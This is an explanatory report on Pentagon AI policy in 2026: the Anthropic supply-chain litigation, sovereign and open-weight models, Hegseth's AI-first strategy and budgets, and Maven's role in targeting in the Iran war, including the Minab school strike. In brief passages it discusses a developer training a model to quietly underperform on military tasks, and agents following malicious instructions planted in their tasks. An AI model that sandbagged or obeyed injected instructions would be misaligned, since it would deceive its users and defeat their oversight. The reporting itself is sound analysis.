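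In one passage, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California used "sovereign" in its older legal sense. Courts give the government more room when it acts as an employer or a customer than when it acts as a sovereign. As a customer, the government can cancel its own order, but forbidding other companies to deal with the seller takes sovereign power. Lin held that the measures against Anthropic were an exercise of that power. Stanley probably did not have this sense in mind, but it describes one way a state can control AI that it did not build and does not own, by making refusal very expensive for the company that owns it.

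The Washington court, by contrast, declined in April to suspend the designation while it heard the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges gave less weight to the financial harm to one company than to the prospect of courts managing the military's AI supply during an active conflict. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, when the judges heard arguments in May, Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" and Karen LeCraft Henderson called the designation "a spectacular overreach".

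On 25 September the court ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one, with Henderson dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude not to perform tasks the Pentagon thought necessary, as quoted in Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that Claude was a risk under the 2018 act.

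The two rulings differ on the law, and they also raise a factual question about how Anthropic could interfere with a model. Lin relied heavily on the evidence that Anthropic cannot touch a model after delivery, while Katsas was concerned with what the company might do before delivery. A developer could train a model to do badly at certain tasks, and the customer's tests might not catch it. The majority's fear is therefore technically plausible, but it applies to every company that trains a model, including those that accept "any lawful use", because a contract clause does not change what is in the weights. Lin pointed out that, by this reasoning, signing would not have helped Anthropic.

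On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even when nobody shows hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided whether to rehear the case by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it probably would in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026). The prediction was based on three major rulings favoring the executive that the court had overturned since 2018, which is a small number to forecast from. The government's appeal against Lin's March order had been on hold in another court until the Washington judges ruled.

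At the start of December 2026, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work that contractors do for it. Lin's ruling still blocks the wider measures, including Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic. The request for a rehearing appears to be pending.

### Keeping a model without its maker

The dispute also suggests that the Pentagon is, in one respect, closer to independence than people might expect. A deployed model is static and Anthropic cannot switch it off, so a copy on a government network would keep working even if the company closed.

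The Pentagon can have a working model without owning it, though. When Hegseth broke with Anthropic, he ordered the company to keep providing its services for up to six months, and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was unhelpful. The Pentagon would have needed the company's help less if it had the right to keep the model and staff who could maintain it. The chief information officer's 180 days ran out at the beginning of September, but Huamani's report from the end of that month still describes removal as something the Pentagon could "continue". That may just be loose wording, but the removal may well be taking longer than planned.

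The right to run one version of a model forever also has limited value, because models quickly become outdated. One that was among the best in March 2026 was well behind by December. Real independence would need either a series of suppliers willing to hand over their weights or a government laboratory that could train its own models.

There is no public sign that the Pentagon trains or owns a frontier model, meaning one that competes with the best commercial systems, or that it plans to. The two programs named in the November release, Maven and the War Data Platform, are not frontier models. The department could be adapting smaller models in secret. A frontier model would be much harder to hide, because training one takes a very large data center, at least several hundred million dollars, and researchers whom private laboratories pay extremely well. But only training its own frontier model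 would fully resolve Katsas's worry, because the Pentagon would then know who had shaped the model and how.

The Pentagon's dependence on Palantir for Maven is a different case. In May 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract to about $1.3 billion. A few months later the Army combined dozens of its Palantir contracts into one agreement worth up to $10 billion over ten years. Vincent reports that use of Maven and spending on it rose sharply in 2026, after the department's leaders ordered that it become a program of record, with its own continuing budget.

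A language model is fairly easy to replace in principle, because another company's model can answer the same question. Maven is harder to replace because units build their working habits around it, connect their own data to it and train people to use it. The models inside such software add to the difficulty, because a dispute with one supplier can force another to rework its product. Palantir and Anthropic, for example, agreed in 2024 to offer Claude to defense agencies on Palantir's platform. Trade associations told Lin's court that their members were having to re-engineer products because of the measures against Anthropic.

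The Pentagon has said nothing to suggest that it sees Palantir as a threat to its sovereignty. Palantir has not publicly tried to limit what the military does with Maven. That makes it an agreeable supplier, but this could change, as it did with Anthropic after two good years. A strong program director on the government's side would help. Vincent reports that in November the department's spokespersons would not confirm who held that job.

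### Open-weight models

Using models with published weights is a cheaper way to get some independence. Anyone can download these models, run them on private machines and train them further. The developer cannot withdraw a copy that somebody already has or monitor how it is used.

American companies have released several open-weight models, including Meta's Llama models since 2023 and two from OpenAI in August 2025. The Pentagon could train one of these on military data inside a classified network and keep the result for as long as it liked. It would have to accept a weaker model, since open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months, and it would need its own engineers to do the work a supplier's staff do now.

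Some open-weight models come with conditions. Meta's terms barred military use of Llama until November 2024, when the company made an exception for American national security agencies and their contractors. Permission still depended on Meta, which is awkward for anyone who wants freedom from supplier limits. OpenAI's 2025 open-weight models came with a much more permissive license. In practice, a license is also harder to enforce against someone who already has the weights, though a government department can't reasonably plan to break it.

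The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and they show how much the four readings differ. A Chinese model on a Pentagon server would be government-run, and its developer could not turn it off. Many of these models have permissive licenses, so it could also be free of supplier limits. The Pentagon would have more control over the software than it ever had over Claude, but officials there would be very unlikely to call it sovereign.

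The objection is partly that a developer might have hidden something in the weights, which is the same fear Katsas had, but here it involves a real adversary. Some evidence also points to more ordinary weaknesses. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, found in September 2025 that agents built on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek were about 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks as agents built on leading American models. Newer models may well do better. Congress used the defense authorization act for 2026 to tell the Pentagon to keep DeepSeek's products off its systems.

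An American open-weight model avoids most of these problems, and it is the only way the Pentagon could satisfy all four readings of "sovereign" without building a frontier laboratory. It is unclear from public documents how far the office has pursued this option. The generative tools the department has advertised most are still closed commercial ones, whose owners keep the weights.

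## Plans, deadlines and budgets

The Pentagon made most of its current plans for AI well before it renamed the office. Hegseth issued a strategy on 9 January 2026, and in April the department published a request for tens of billions of dollars for AI and drones. These documents include dates and sums missing from the November statement. But outsiders can check few of the dates, and in mid-November the Senate's version of the 2027 defense budget was still a committee draft.

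### What "AI-first" requires

The Department of War (2026) sent the strategy as a memo to its senior leaders, the heads of its agencies and the combatant commanders, who each run operations in one region, such as the Pacific, or one field, such as special operations. Hegseth told them to make the military an "AI-first" force. He described military AI as a race and listed the American advantages he wanted to exploit, including computing power, private capital and two decades of operational data.

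Under his definition of "AI-first", staff are supposed to ask how they would have designed a process if today's AI had existed at the time, and then rebuild it that way. Adding AI to an existing process does not count. For example, a supply office that uses a chatbot to write its weekly spare-parts report has only sped up an old routine. An AI-first office might drop the report and let commanders query the stock records whenever they need to.

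The more routine orders came with time limits, which work out as follows:

- By 8 February, every military department, combatant command and agency had to choose at least three projects of its own to follow the pace-setting ones. Service chiefs and combatant commanders each had to name an "AI Integration Lead", and components had to give the CDAO their current data catalogs.
- By 10 March, each component had to submit a plan for hiring and developing AI staff.
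- By 9 April, the CDAO had to set benchmarks for "model objectivity", since Hegseth did not want models with what he called ideological tuning.
- By 8 July, the acquisition chief had to add the "any lawful use" language to the department's standard contract terms for AI.
- By 9 July, each pace-setting project had to hold a first demonstration, with the organization that would eventually use the product taking part.

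Commanders also have a financial reason to comply. If an exercise makes no meaningful use of AI and autonomous systems, the Pentagon's head of cost assessment will review its funding.

Most of these deadlines are for lists, plans and appointments that stay inside the department. The projects report monthly to Feinberg and Michael, and the memo doesn't provide for publishing the results. Hegseth and his deputies can therefore use the deadlines to hold people to account, but the public mostly can't tell whether the deadlines were met.

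### Barriers and speed

Hegseth wanted the department to treat obstacles to AI "as if we were at war". His list covers data sharing, contracting, hiring, testing and authorizations to operate, which are the security approvals software needs before it can run on a military network. He asked for quick reciprocity on those approvals, so that the Air Force, for example, could accept one the Army had already granted instead of repeating the work.

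A monthly Barrier Removal Board, run by Michael's directorate, can waive any requirement not set by statute, such as an internal rule about how long to test a program. The CDAO also gained the power to order the release of any department data to cleared users with a valid purpose, within security guidelines. An office that refuses a CDAO data request has seven days to justify the refusal to Michael.

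The most ambitious target is to get the latest models to military users within 30 days of their public release. Hegseth told the CDAO to arrange this with suppliers and made it a "primary procurement criterion". Models go out of date quickly, but the 30 days also have to cover security checks, installation on separate classified networks and any test of whether the new model is worse than the old one at a particular military task. A new model might write better code but be worse at reading radar reports, and a unit would want to know that before switching.

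FPRI's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China’s Diffusion Model* (2026), from an American foreign policy think tank, lists the 30-day rule as one of three plausible reasons the strategy could fail. Forced data sharing is another, because it exposes more data to intruders and spies. The article's assessment of the pace-setting projects is more hopeful. A few of them could force the department to fix data access and security approvals, and every other component would then have to copy the results. The United States could then get ahead of China by learning and replacing things faster.

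Hegseth's measures follow from his slogan, "Speed wins". The CDAO had to devise measures of "deployment velocity" and operational cycle time for each project, and according to Air University, he gave it 30 days to define the measure of deployment velocity. It also had to measure how much people use AI systems and how the systems affect missions. Future funding is to depend mainly on use and mission impact.

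This gives project leaders who want to keep their budgets a reason to get as many people as possible to log in, whether or not the tool helps them, because use is easy to count. Mission impact would be a better measure, but it is much harder to agree on. The CDAO also had to design the measures for projects it was responsible for supporting, so it could choose ones that made those projects look successful.

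Hegseth wrote in the memo that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment means that a system pursues the goals its operators intend, but in a bureaucracy it can also mean that offices agree with one another. It is unclear from the memo which he meant, though the research meaning seems more likely in a passage about military AI. If so, he was telling the department to accept some risk that its systems would not do what their users wanted, without saying how much.

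### The seven projects

Each pace-setting project has a single leader and a sponsoring organization. The most useful public account of their progress is CDAO's *Organization*, a page on the office's old website that listed its milestones as of July 2026. The table combines those milestones with the aims in the January memo. All seven projects shared the 9 July deadline for a first demonstration.

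| Project | What it should build, and for whom | Later or more specific deadline | Milestones listed by July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | A competition in which elite units and technology firms find, test and spread new ways of fighting with AI, and against it | None in the memo | Launched with Special Operations Command; new drone capabilities in the field, with trained operators, in 90 days |
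| Agent Network | AI agents for commanders and their staffs, from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes | First targeting agents within the first year | Launched with Indo-Pacific Command |
| Ender's Foundry | AI-enabled simulations for developers and fighting units | None in the memo | None |
| Open Arsenal | A faster route from technical intelligence to new weapons | None in the memo, though the aim is "hours not years" | None |
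| Project Grant | A more active form of deterrence with "interpretable results" | None in the memo | None |
| GenAI.mil | Commercial models for three million staff, at all classification levels | New models within 30 days of release | A million users |
| Enterprise Agents | A playbook for building and deploying agents that do office work | None in the memo | None |

Swarm Forge has the best claim to being past the prototype stage. Ninety days from development to trained operators is very quick for the Pentagon, where new equipment often takes years. Equipping a few special operations units is also easier than equipping a whole army, and the memo calls for the project to "scale" what works.

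GenAI.mil is the other project that was clearly delivered, although it opened a month before the strategy adopted it. AFCEA reported that Stanley told an audience the office had "recreated the entire generative AI experience" rather than just linking remotely to the companies' tools. In July the CDAO described the tools as certified for controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret. By September it was advertising access at that level "and above", so the site may have been getting closer to the "all classification levels" in the memo.

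The CDAO's website lists no milestones for the other four projects, which is weak evidence that they have delivered nothing. The CDAO may have posted only its best news, and some of the work is probably secret, since Open Arsenal and Project Grant belong to the intelligence group and the strategy has a classified annex.

Open Arsenal's aim of "hours" is plausible for some jobs but not others. If engineers took apart a captured drone and found the radio frequency it used, they could perhaps write new settings for a jammer that same day, but they could not design and build a missile that fast. Project Grant is less clear. Its stated purpose is to replace "static postures and speculation" with "dynamic pressure", which may mean adjusting military moves to see how an opponent reacts. The 2027 budget includes a classified request for "AI-Enabled Deterrence" that sounds similar, but the department's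 budget overview does not connect the two.

Both intelligence projects also depend on people outside the office. Malpass, the deputy for intelligence, said at a conference covered by AFCEA that investments in AI by the intelligence agencies "need to be matched by investments on our side". If the agencies produce reports much faster but military staffs don't read them any faster, the reports will pile up.

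### Agent Network

Agent Network, one of the more ambitious projects, was still far from finished. It is meant to use AI agents for everything from campaign planning to "kill chain execution". An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that carries out a task of several steps by itself. It can search files, run other software and choose what to do next. A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it and checking the damage.

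The CDAO launched the project with Indo-Pacific Command, the headquarters that would run an American war with China. It planned to work in phases, starting with an "agent framework" and deploying "initial targeting agents within the first year". Starting with the framework makes sense because software of this kind normally controls which data an agent can read, which tools it can use and which actions need a person's approval. It also records what each agent did, which investigators would need after a mistaken strike.

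Suppose analysts at the command are tracking a missile launcher that moves between hiding places on an island. One targeting agent could gather the latest satellite and radio reports and estimate where the launcher is now. Another could check which aircraft and ships have a suitable weapon in range. An officer would then get a short list of options, with the evidence for each, instead of having to combine a dozen feeds by hand. This is decision support, because the officer still chooses. The public description does not rule out a broader meaning of "execution", such as an agent that sends the chosen order to a ship.

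The agents were not late when Stanley made his statement. The strategy created the project in January 2026 and the CDAO had announced the launch by July, so the first year should end between January and July 2027. It is unclear whether Indo-Pacific Command has already received any agents. The wording is also loose, since a couple of agents that a small staff used in a trial would probably qualify as "initial".

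A phased start is reasonable for software that helps choose bombing targets, but a project at this stage has not moved far beyond prototypes.

### The 2026 budget

Press reports about Pentagon AI spending often mix up requests, which are what the president asks Congress for, with appropriations, which are what Congress allows the department to spend. The largest AI figures of the past two years are all requests.

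The Pentagon asked for $13.4 billion for AI and autonomy in fiscal 2026, which ran from October 2025 to September 2026. According to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Seeks $13.4 bn for AI and Autonomy FY 2026 Budget Request* (2025), this was the first time these technologies had a dedicated budget line. Aerial drones made up $9.4 billion of the request, and surface and underwater vessels about $2.4 billion. That left about $1.6 billion for everything else, including the kind of software the CDAO provides.

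Congress passed a defense appropriations act for 2026. The Department of War's *FY 2026 DD 1414 Base for Reprogramming Actions* (2026), which the acting comptroller sent to the defense committees in March, gives the baseline figures for moving money between accounts under that act. Some AI funding therefore became law, but the $13.4 billion is the amount requested, and Congress often changes individual lines. The January strategy was also going to draw on money from the One Big Beautiful Bill, the 2025 tax and spending law, and on a reserve held back from other programs.

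The office directly manages much smaller sums. HigherGov's *Enterprise Platforms and Capabilities Software Pilot Program*, an entry on a commercial site that tracks federal budgets, lists the CDAO as the main agency carrying out a new program for data, analytics and AI tools. The 2026 request for the program was $402.8 million, about 3% of the headline figure for AI and autonomy. The Pentagon requested another $582.6 million for Alpha-1, which pays for shared AI tools and prototypes. HigherGov's *Alpha-1 Development Activities* names only the Office of the Secretary of Defense as the manager of that line. The CDAO was one part of that large headquarters staff, so it is harder to say how much of the Alpha-1 money it controlled.

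### The 2027 request

The 2027 request was much larger. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) lists $102.5 billion for new technology and autonomy, divided as follows.

| Item | Amount requested | Where the money would go |
|---|---|---|
| Drone Dominance | $53.6 billion | Defense Autonomous Warfare Group |
| Sovereign AI Infrastructure | $46.0 billion | Office of the Secretary ($29.5 billion) and the Defense Information Systems Agency ($16.5 billion) |
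| AI-Enabled Deterrence | $2.4 billion | Office of the Secretary; details are classified |
| Extra money for the pace-setting projects | $0.5 billion | Office of the Secretary, through Alpha-1 |

Drones again take the largest share. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reports that the budget of the autonomous warfare group, a little-known office that works with American commandos, would rise from $225.9 million in 2026 to $54.6 billion, roughly 240 times as much. The slides in the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) describe the $53.6 billion as a "multi-year investment", so the group would not have to spend it all in 2027. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Understanding the President’s FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War* notes that Hegseth also announced a new command for autonomous warfare. None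 of this money is for the office that became the SIO.

The $46 billion budget item is more relevant to Stanley's statement because it has the word "sovereign" in its title. The Pentagon was using the word for computing hardware seven months before he used it. It complained in the budget that offices had been buying separate clusters of graphics processors, the chips that run AI models, as needs arose. It wanted "government-owned AI infrastructure" instead: a shared backbone, regional computing centers inside and outside the continental United States, and small computing units in containers that troops could take into the field. DefenseScoop reports that the plans include hardened data centers at several sites, all approved for highly classified work.

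The budget request is the best clue so far to what "sovereign" might mean in the mission sentence. It favors the reading in which the government runs the models on its own networks, and adds that the government would own the machines too. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure* explains that this is appealing because the Pentagon could run its most sensitive work on hardware it controls, under its own rules. However, some of the money would pay for facilities that contractors own and operate.

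The plan also includes a "strategic training core", which the budget overview doesn't describe further. If this is a center for training AI models, it is the closest thing to a public hint that the Pentagon wants to build its own large models, and the sum would certainly be enough to try. But the department could equally use such a center to adapt other developers' models to military data.

The extra $500 million for the pace-setting projects is modest by comparison. It would mostly go toward automating work inside the department, in cyber operations, intelligence reports, manufacturing and maintenance. The overview does not divide the money among the seven projects, so it gives no figure for Agent Network.

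### What Congress has approved

All four items in the table depend on a $350 billion "mandatory" request, separate from the $1.1 trillion the Pentagon sought through regular yearly appropriations. The Pentagon hoped to get the $350 billion through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain budget bills by a simple majority. Novelly (2026), in *‘A terrible risk’*, reported in June that Senate appropriators doubted there would be another reconciliation bill.

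The department took a risk by putting nearly all its new AI infrastructure money in the mandatory request. It could have moved part of the $46 billion into the regular budget to be surer of getting it. But munitions, missile defense and F-35 fighters were also in that request, so the choice does not show that the Pentagon considered AI unimportant.

The Senate Appropriations Committee disliked the approach. Its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* says that none of the progress it wanted would come from "one-time infusions of cash alone". The committee moved nearly $69 billion of the mandatory request into the regular bill. According to *Defense, 2027*, a summary by the committee's Republicans, this included $3 billion more for the autonomous warfare group, under 6% of the Drone Dominance request. It is unclear how much of the $46 billion for AI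 infrastructure, if any, the committee kept.

Even the $3 billion was only a proposal. The Senate Appropriations Committee's bill, *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), was a draft dated 15 November, two days after the renaming. Fiscal 2027 had begun on 1 October, so the department was presumably running on temporary funding, which normally stops agencies from starting new programs.

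In early June 2026, Trump issued two directives telling the government, and national security agencies in particular, to adopt AI faster. Lackey (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, points out that the White House then asked Congress for $87.6 billion in emergency funds but set aside none for the AI software those directives called for. The closest item was $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy", with no further detail.

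Lackey admits that his company, Onebrief, sells AI planning software to military commands, so he has an interest in the argument. He says commands buy most of their software with money from operations and maintenance accounts, which also pay for training, flying hours and repairs. The war with Iran, which began on 28 February, had cost at least $29 billion by May and drained those accounts. A commander who had to choose between a software subscription and keeping aircraft flying would probably choose the aircraft. An AI tool funded this way has little protection when urgent needs arise, unlike one with a dedicated budget line.

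### From "AI-first" to "SI-First"

The November release describes the office as "enabling an 'SI-First' military" but does not define the phrase. The only detailed definition is of "AI-first", which Hegseth described in January as rebuilding each process around the technology. Since federal agencies must now treat SI as another name for AI, the two slogans mean the same thing and a commander has the same duties under both. The January deadlines did not restart, and the 30-day rule for new models did not change.

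The release that Newsroom America carried mentions no new program, no deadline for one and no funding amount, and none of these seems to have followed by early December.

The renaming did make the January plan a little harder to follow. Hegseth had promised "single accountable leaders" for the projects, and in September the office's website listed nine senior officials. By late November, Vincent found only Stanley and Mapes on the leadership page, and the redesign had removed basic information about the office's priorities. An anonymous source told her that several senior posts were empty. The projects may still have leaders, but the public can no longer look up who runs the divisions responsible for them.

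The April budget is somewhat at odds with Stanley's claim about prototypes. The Pentagon requested the extra money for the pace-setting projects under "system development and demonstration", a category for work before regular production. Budget categories are only a rough guide. The Pentagon put its huge drone request under "Advanced Component Development and Prototypes", even though the request includes $16.9 billion largely for buying unmanned systems. Still, in April the department expected the pace-setting projects to need development money until at least the autumn of 2027.

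## What is already in use

Stanley's claim, "We have moved beyond experimental prototypes," is the easiest in the statement for outsiders to check, and Military AI also picked it out. The office's best evidence for it is Maven, GenAI.mil and the War Data Platform. All three are in use, but the public knows much more about how many people have access to them than about how well they work.

### How Maven turns data into a target

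On the screen, the Maven Smart System is a map. The fullest public account of what lies behind it is CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from a Washington think tank that read some of Palantir's unpublished documentation. A strike planned in Maven goes roughly like this:

1. Maven gathers data from many sources. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed it from 179 sources in 2024, and the number has since grown. They can include drone video, radar, intercepted signals and written reports.
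2. Computer-vision models, which engineers train to recognize objects in images, search the pictures. They draw a yellow box around anything that looks like, say, a missile launcher.
3. An analyst checks the label, and a user can then select the object as a target.
4. A recommendation algorithm ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could hit it. The user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel.
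5. The user picks one, orders the strike, and watches the sensor feeds to see what it did.

People act at three of these steps: they confirm what the object is, choose it as a target, and order the attack. But the software largely determines what they look at first, and an analyst who spends the day checking yellow boxes has less time to look for a launcher the model missed.

Commanders can also ask Maven for targets of a certain kind, such as radar stations, ranked by importance, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). After an attack, Maven can process the damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes.

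The ranking relies partly on a large language model, which until this year was Anthropic's Claude. Analysts can use such a model to question the system in plain English and to look for patterns across thousands of detections. Accounts differ on the model's role in choosing targets. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest, while according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, it suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war. Both may describe the same work, since a ranked list of "points of interest" is close to a target list. DefenseScoop reported that the Pentagon was poised to move its classified AI work off Anthropic by October, and it is unclear which model Maven now uses for this.

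### From a paid demonstration to a program of record

Project Maven began with Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel who wanted AI to go through drone video. When the deputy secretary of defense asked for a demonstration, one of Cukor's colleagues went to San Francisco and paid a startup $120,000 for the training work, according to Lawfare. The project started in 2017 with a team of about 45 people. At the time, analysts could spend sixteen hours a day watching footage for small anomalies.

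The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reports that the team built and tested prototypes in short rounds instead of following the usual procurement process, in which one organization writes the requirements, another develops the technology, and each finishes before the next starts. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over as the main contractor.

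Better image recognition was not enough. In his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) for a House subcommittee hearing in May, Stanley recalled analysts "swiveling between eight disconnected screens". The team put engineers alongside military users and built the software around their work, which turned a video-labeling program into one for planning strikes.

On 9 March 2026 Feinberg ordered that Maven become a program of record and moved its oversight to the CDAO. The CDAO had previously shared the work with the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which handled the imagery. Feinberg's reason was that the new status would bring "stable funding", according to the memo quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Particle.news' *Pentagon Makes Palantir’s Maven an Official Program of Record*, which summarizes a Reuters story,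 gives September as the date for the change. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met that date.

Stanley seems to have mixed feelings about Maven's status as a program of record. In the same May testimony, he said that programs of record are "built for scale" but "not built for speed", and he blamed older ones for delivering technology that was obsolete on arrival. The status protects Maven's funding, but it could also slow the quick rounds of building and testing that made the software good.

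The department requested $2.3 billion in 2027 funding for Maven and the Joint Fires Network, a related system for managing battles. CSIS does not say how much each would receive, and Congress had not approved the request by mid-November.

The number of Maven users is also somewhat uncertain. It was reportedly more than 20,000 in May 2025. Palantir says the number doubles every six months, and CSIS used that rate to estimate about 80,000. In May 2026, Stanley put it at "over 50 thousand". Either growth had slowed or the two sides count users differently, but even the lower figure is two and a half times the one from May 2025.

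Activity figures are better evidence of regular use. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense (*‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*, 2026) that during the Iran campaign, use rose 38% from one month to the next on unclassified networks and 89% on classified ones. Peak daily use of language models rose 4,425%, to about 20 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that these models read and write. Divided among 50,000 people, that is 400,000 tokens each in one day, more than a heavy user of a commercial chatbot consumes. Most of it was therefore probably automated processing of reports and data, with only a small part coming from people typing questions.

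Maven has also spread beyond targeting. In Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026), Stanley says it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, and that the department is adding supply chains, budgets, simulation and unit readiness. One of these additions came out of the Iran war, when planners found they needed to check their operations against a 90-day picture of munitions stocks. The Marine Corps now requires its units to file situation reports through an app in Maven. The Alaska National Guard used Maven to respond to storms in November 2025.

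Maven is past the prototype stage. Every combatant command uses it, it has been used in a war, and the Pentagon has ordered permanent funding. The newest parts, including the tools users have for building their own AI agents, are less settled, as are the supply and budget functions that Stanley described in September as work in progress. The wider plan that Maven supports, to link the sensors and weapons of all the services and their allies, was in worse shape in April 2025, when the Government Accountability Office found no framework to guide the work and little tracking of progress toward specific goals.

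### 13,000 targets in 38 days

Stanley has repeatedly cited 13,000 targets in 38 days to show what Maven did in Operation Epic Fury, the American air and missile campaign against Iran. His wording varies. He told Congress that Maven and the War Data Platform had "enabled" the strikes, while GovCIO's *DOW Restructures AI Enterprise to Accelerate Battlefield Innovation* reports him saying that Maven helped to identify and coordinate them.

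The figure counts everything the military struck, whether a missile base that American intelligence had watched for twenty years or a truck that a model spotted that morning. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave the same total on 8 April. LatestLY's *US Iran War Over 13000 Targets Struck in Operation Epic Fury* quotes him as saying that more than 4,000 were "dynamic" targets, which emerged during the fighting. That leaves up to 9,000 others, many of which planners had presumably chosen in advance.

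Nobody has published how many of the targets began as a yellow box, or how many of the software's suggestions people rejected. The Pentagon declined to give Breaking Defense specific examples of what Maven had produced in the war. The total does not show how many strikes destroyed what they hit, whether each target was what planners thought it was, or how many civilians died.

Stanley has also overstated the figure. AFCEA's *DOW, DIA Stress and Invest in AI Needs for the Future* quotes him telling a conference that American forces were "executing more than 1,000 a day" and then citing 13,000 in 38 days. The second figure averages about 340 a day. The force did pass 1,000 in the first 24 hours. By day 29 the total was above 11,000, according to CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026), so the average was about 380 a day up to then and a little over 200 afterward.

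He compared this with the 13 or 14 targets a day that the Army's artillery school teaches a fire support cell to handle. But one cell in one headquarters can't be fairly compared with a whole regional command that has bombers, warships and cruise missiles. In 1991 the coalition against Iraq flew tens of thousands of strike sorties in six weeks without any AI, so much of the strike volume in Iran is due to the number of aircraft.

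Exercises run by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps in 2023 and 2024 are better evidence that Maven saves work. The corps's targeting cell, with about 20 people, matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000. The comparison may overstate Maven's effect because the exercises didn't involve enemy fire, but that is unlikely to explain a hundredfold difference in staffing.

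These are all measures of speed, volume or staffing. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but its article has no accuracy figures to support the claim about rigor and judgment. The Pentagon may well have such figures, but it has not released any from Iran.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the campaign, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian officials say at least 156 people died, including 120 children, and other counts are higher. The school was less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guards naval base and had once been inside its perimeter. Amnesty International's satellite images show that a wall between the two appeared between 2013 and 2016, and by 2026 the school had its own website.

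A UN fact-finding mission reported in September that it had "reasonable grounds to believe" the United States carried out the strike on the school in Minab. The mission found that the US had failed to do "everything feasible" to verify that the school was a military objective (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*). It classed the attack as indiscriminate, which is a war crime. It reached the same conclusion about a strike that day on a sports center and houses in Lamerd, which killed 22 civilians. Central Command denies carrying out the Lamerd strike, but its commander told Congress in May that the Minab attack "correlated" with an American one.

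The State Department called the UN's work not credible, according to *Deadly US strike on Iran school may have been a war crime* (Yeung, 2026). The lawyer Gabor Rona makes a more useful criticism in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* (2026), where he argues that the mission could have said more to make its case convincing.

The American military has not yet published its inquiry, so the public knows about the software's part in the strike only from leaks, which have shifted over time. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and blamed "human error in wartime". Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* gave a similar account from its sources. Reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt that the building was military unless they compared new satellite images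 with old ones.

In Klare's more troubling account of Central Command's preliminary assessment, the maps did not show that the building was now a school, and the building went onto an AI-generated target list without enough human supervision. He still considers it unclear whether AI played a role in the strike.

Two later reports describe missed or ignored warnings. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN that the platform the Pentagon uses to develop targets had repeatedly flagged old intelligence for re-checking, and that officials skipped the checks for "expediency". It is unclear whether that platform was Maven. According to The Decoder's summary, the Los Angeles Times reported that an intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but that the note went unseen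 because the military's systems did not share data.

If both reports are right, people overrode some software that worked, and other software failed because nobody had connected it. In neither case would a model have mistaken a school for a barracks. Militaries misidentified buildings long before AI. In 1999, American bombers hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and the US government blamed outdated maps.

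That doesn't rule out Maven as a contributing cause. A force that plans to hit 1,000 targets in a day has to approve one every 86 seconds on average, with many teams working in parallel. Software makes that pace possible, and people working at that pace have a reason to skip a check that might take an analyst an hour, so "human error" and "AI" are compatible explanations. Klare quotes Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a British think tank, who fears that approval will become "a mere formality" because people trust the machine's output.

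The inquiry could settle much of this by showing where the target record came from, when somebody last checked it, and who dismissed the alerts. Investigators sent their findings to Central Command in April, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT. An official blamed the delay on failures that went back years and needed more study. AP (2026) pointed out in July that the military had had evidence of what happened almost from the start. In September the Pentagon would say only that an investigation was ongoing.

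Stanley does not accept that speed and care are opposed. At a conference covered by Breaking Defense, he said that he is "very worried" about mistakes, and that a person and a machine that check each other will make fewer of them. The idea is sound and could have saved the school if somebody had acted on the alerts, but it depends on people having time to check.

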